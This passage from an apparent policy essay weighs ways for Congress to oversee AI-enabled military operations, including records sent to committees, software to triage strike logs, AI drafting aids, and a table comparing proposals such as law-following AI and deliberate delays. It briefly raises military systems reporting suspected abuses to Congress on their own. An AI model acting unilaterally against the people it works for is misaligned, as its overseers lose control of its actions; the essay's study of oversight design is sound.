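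A log is of little use to Congress if the Pentagon keeps it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether systems could send real-time updates to designated committees, or report suspected abuses on their own. This would reduce Congress's dependence on executive reporting, since no official would have to decide to tell it anything. The idea would meet fierce resistance on grounds of secrecy. A live feed from military systems would be a tempting target for foreign spies, and the executive would still choose what went into it. Delayed or sealed records, which a committee could open after a death or a formal request, seem more realistic.

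### Faster reading for Congress

If Congress had such records, it would need help to read them. At ten minutes a record, one staffer would need about 2,170 hours, or roughly a working year, to read the records of the 13,000 strikes on Iran. Software could pick out the few hundred in which the data was old or the approval took seconds, and people could read those closely. This seems the best use of AI for legislators, and Congress could buy the tools itself.

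O'Keefe and colleagues go further and ask whether AI could help members negotiate and draft bipartisan laws quickly. It could probably shorten the drafting. It might also find compromises that tired negotiators miss, such as a withdrawal date both sides could accept. But they concede that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", driven more by party than by any shared interest in its own powers. An executive agency can act on what its software finds as soon as one person agrees, while Congress needs agreement among hundreds of members who answer to different voters.

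The senators who switched sides on Iran within a day in June did so after lunch with the president, not because they had misread anything. An AI assistant that summarised the resolution in a second would have left them with the same choice, and might only have given them more time to be lobbied.

### How the proposals compare

The veto column refers to the Congress that meets in January 2027. Any proposal marked "no" could still become law if the president agreed to it, most likely as part of a bill he needs.

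| Proposal | Does it take effect before the act? | Can it pass over a veto? | Does it depend on the executive's own reporting? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's framework statute | Limits on use do; notice does not | No | Heavily | Committees, by withholding money |
| Authorisation by class of system | Yes | No | Yes, for what the systems actually do | Congress, by letting the authority expire |
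| Statutory human control of nuclear launch | Yes | No, but a president signed a weaker version in 2024 | Yes | Mainly officers who refuse an illegal order |
| Automatic funding cut-off with hostilities defined | Yes in law; in an emergency, from day 20 | No | Less for large wars, heavily for secret operations | Budget officials; courts, if a chamber can sue |
| Refusing new war money | No | There is nothing to veto | Little | Either chamber, or 41 senators |
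| Act first, then apply to a judge | Only for repeated acts | No | Heavily | A special court |
| Suit by a chamber, with deadlines | No | The deadlines cannot; a House suit needs no new law | Partly | Courts, if they find standing and the president obeys |
| Law-following AI | Yes, even at machine speed | No | Heavily, for proof that the limits work | Independent testers with access |
| Deliberate delays | Yes | No | Yes | The software itself, if nobody switches the delay off |
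| Records for reconstruction | No | No | Less, if they go straight to Congress | Committees and auditors |
| AI tools for legislators | Only if members already want to act | Congress can buy them from its own budget | Yes, for the data | No enforcement needed |
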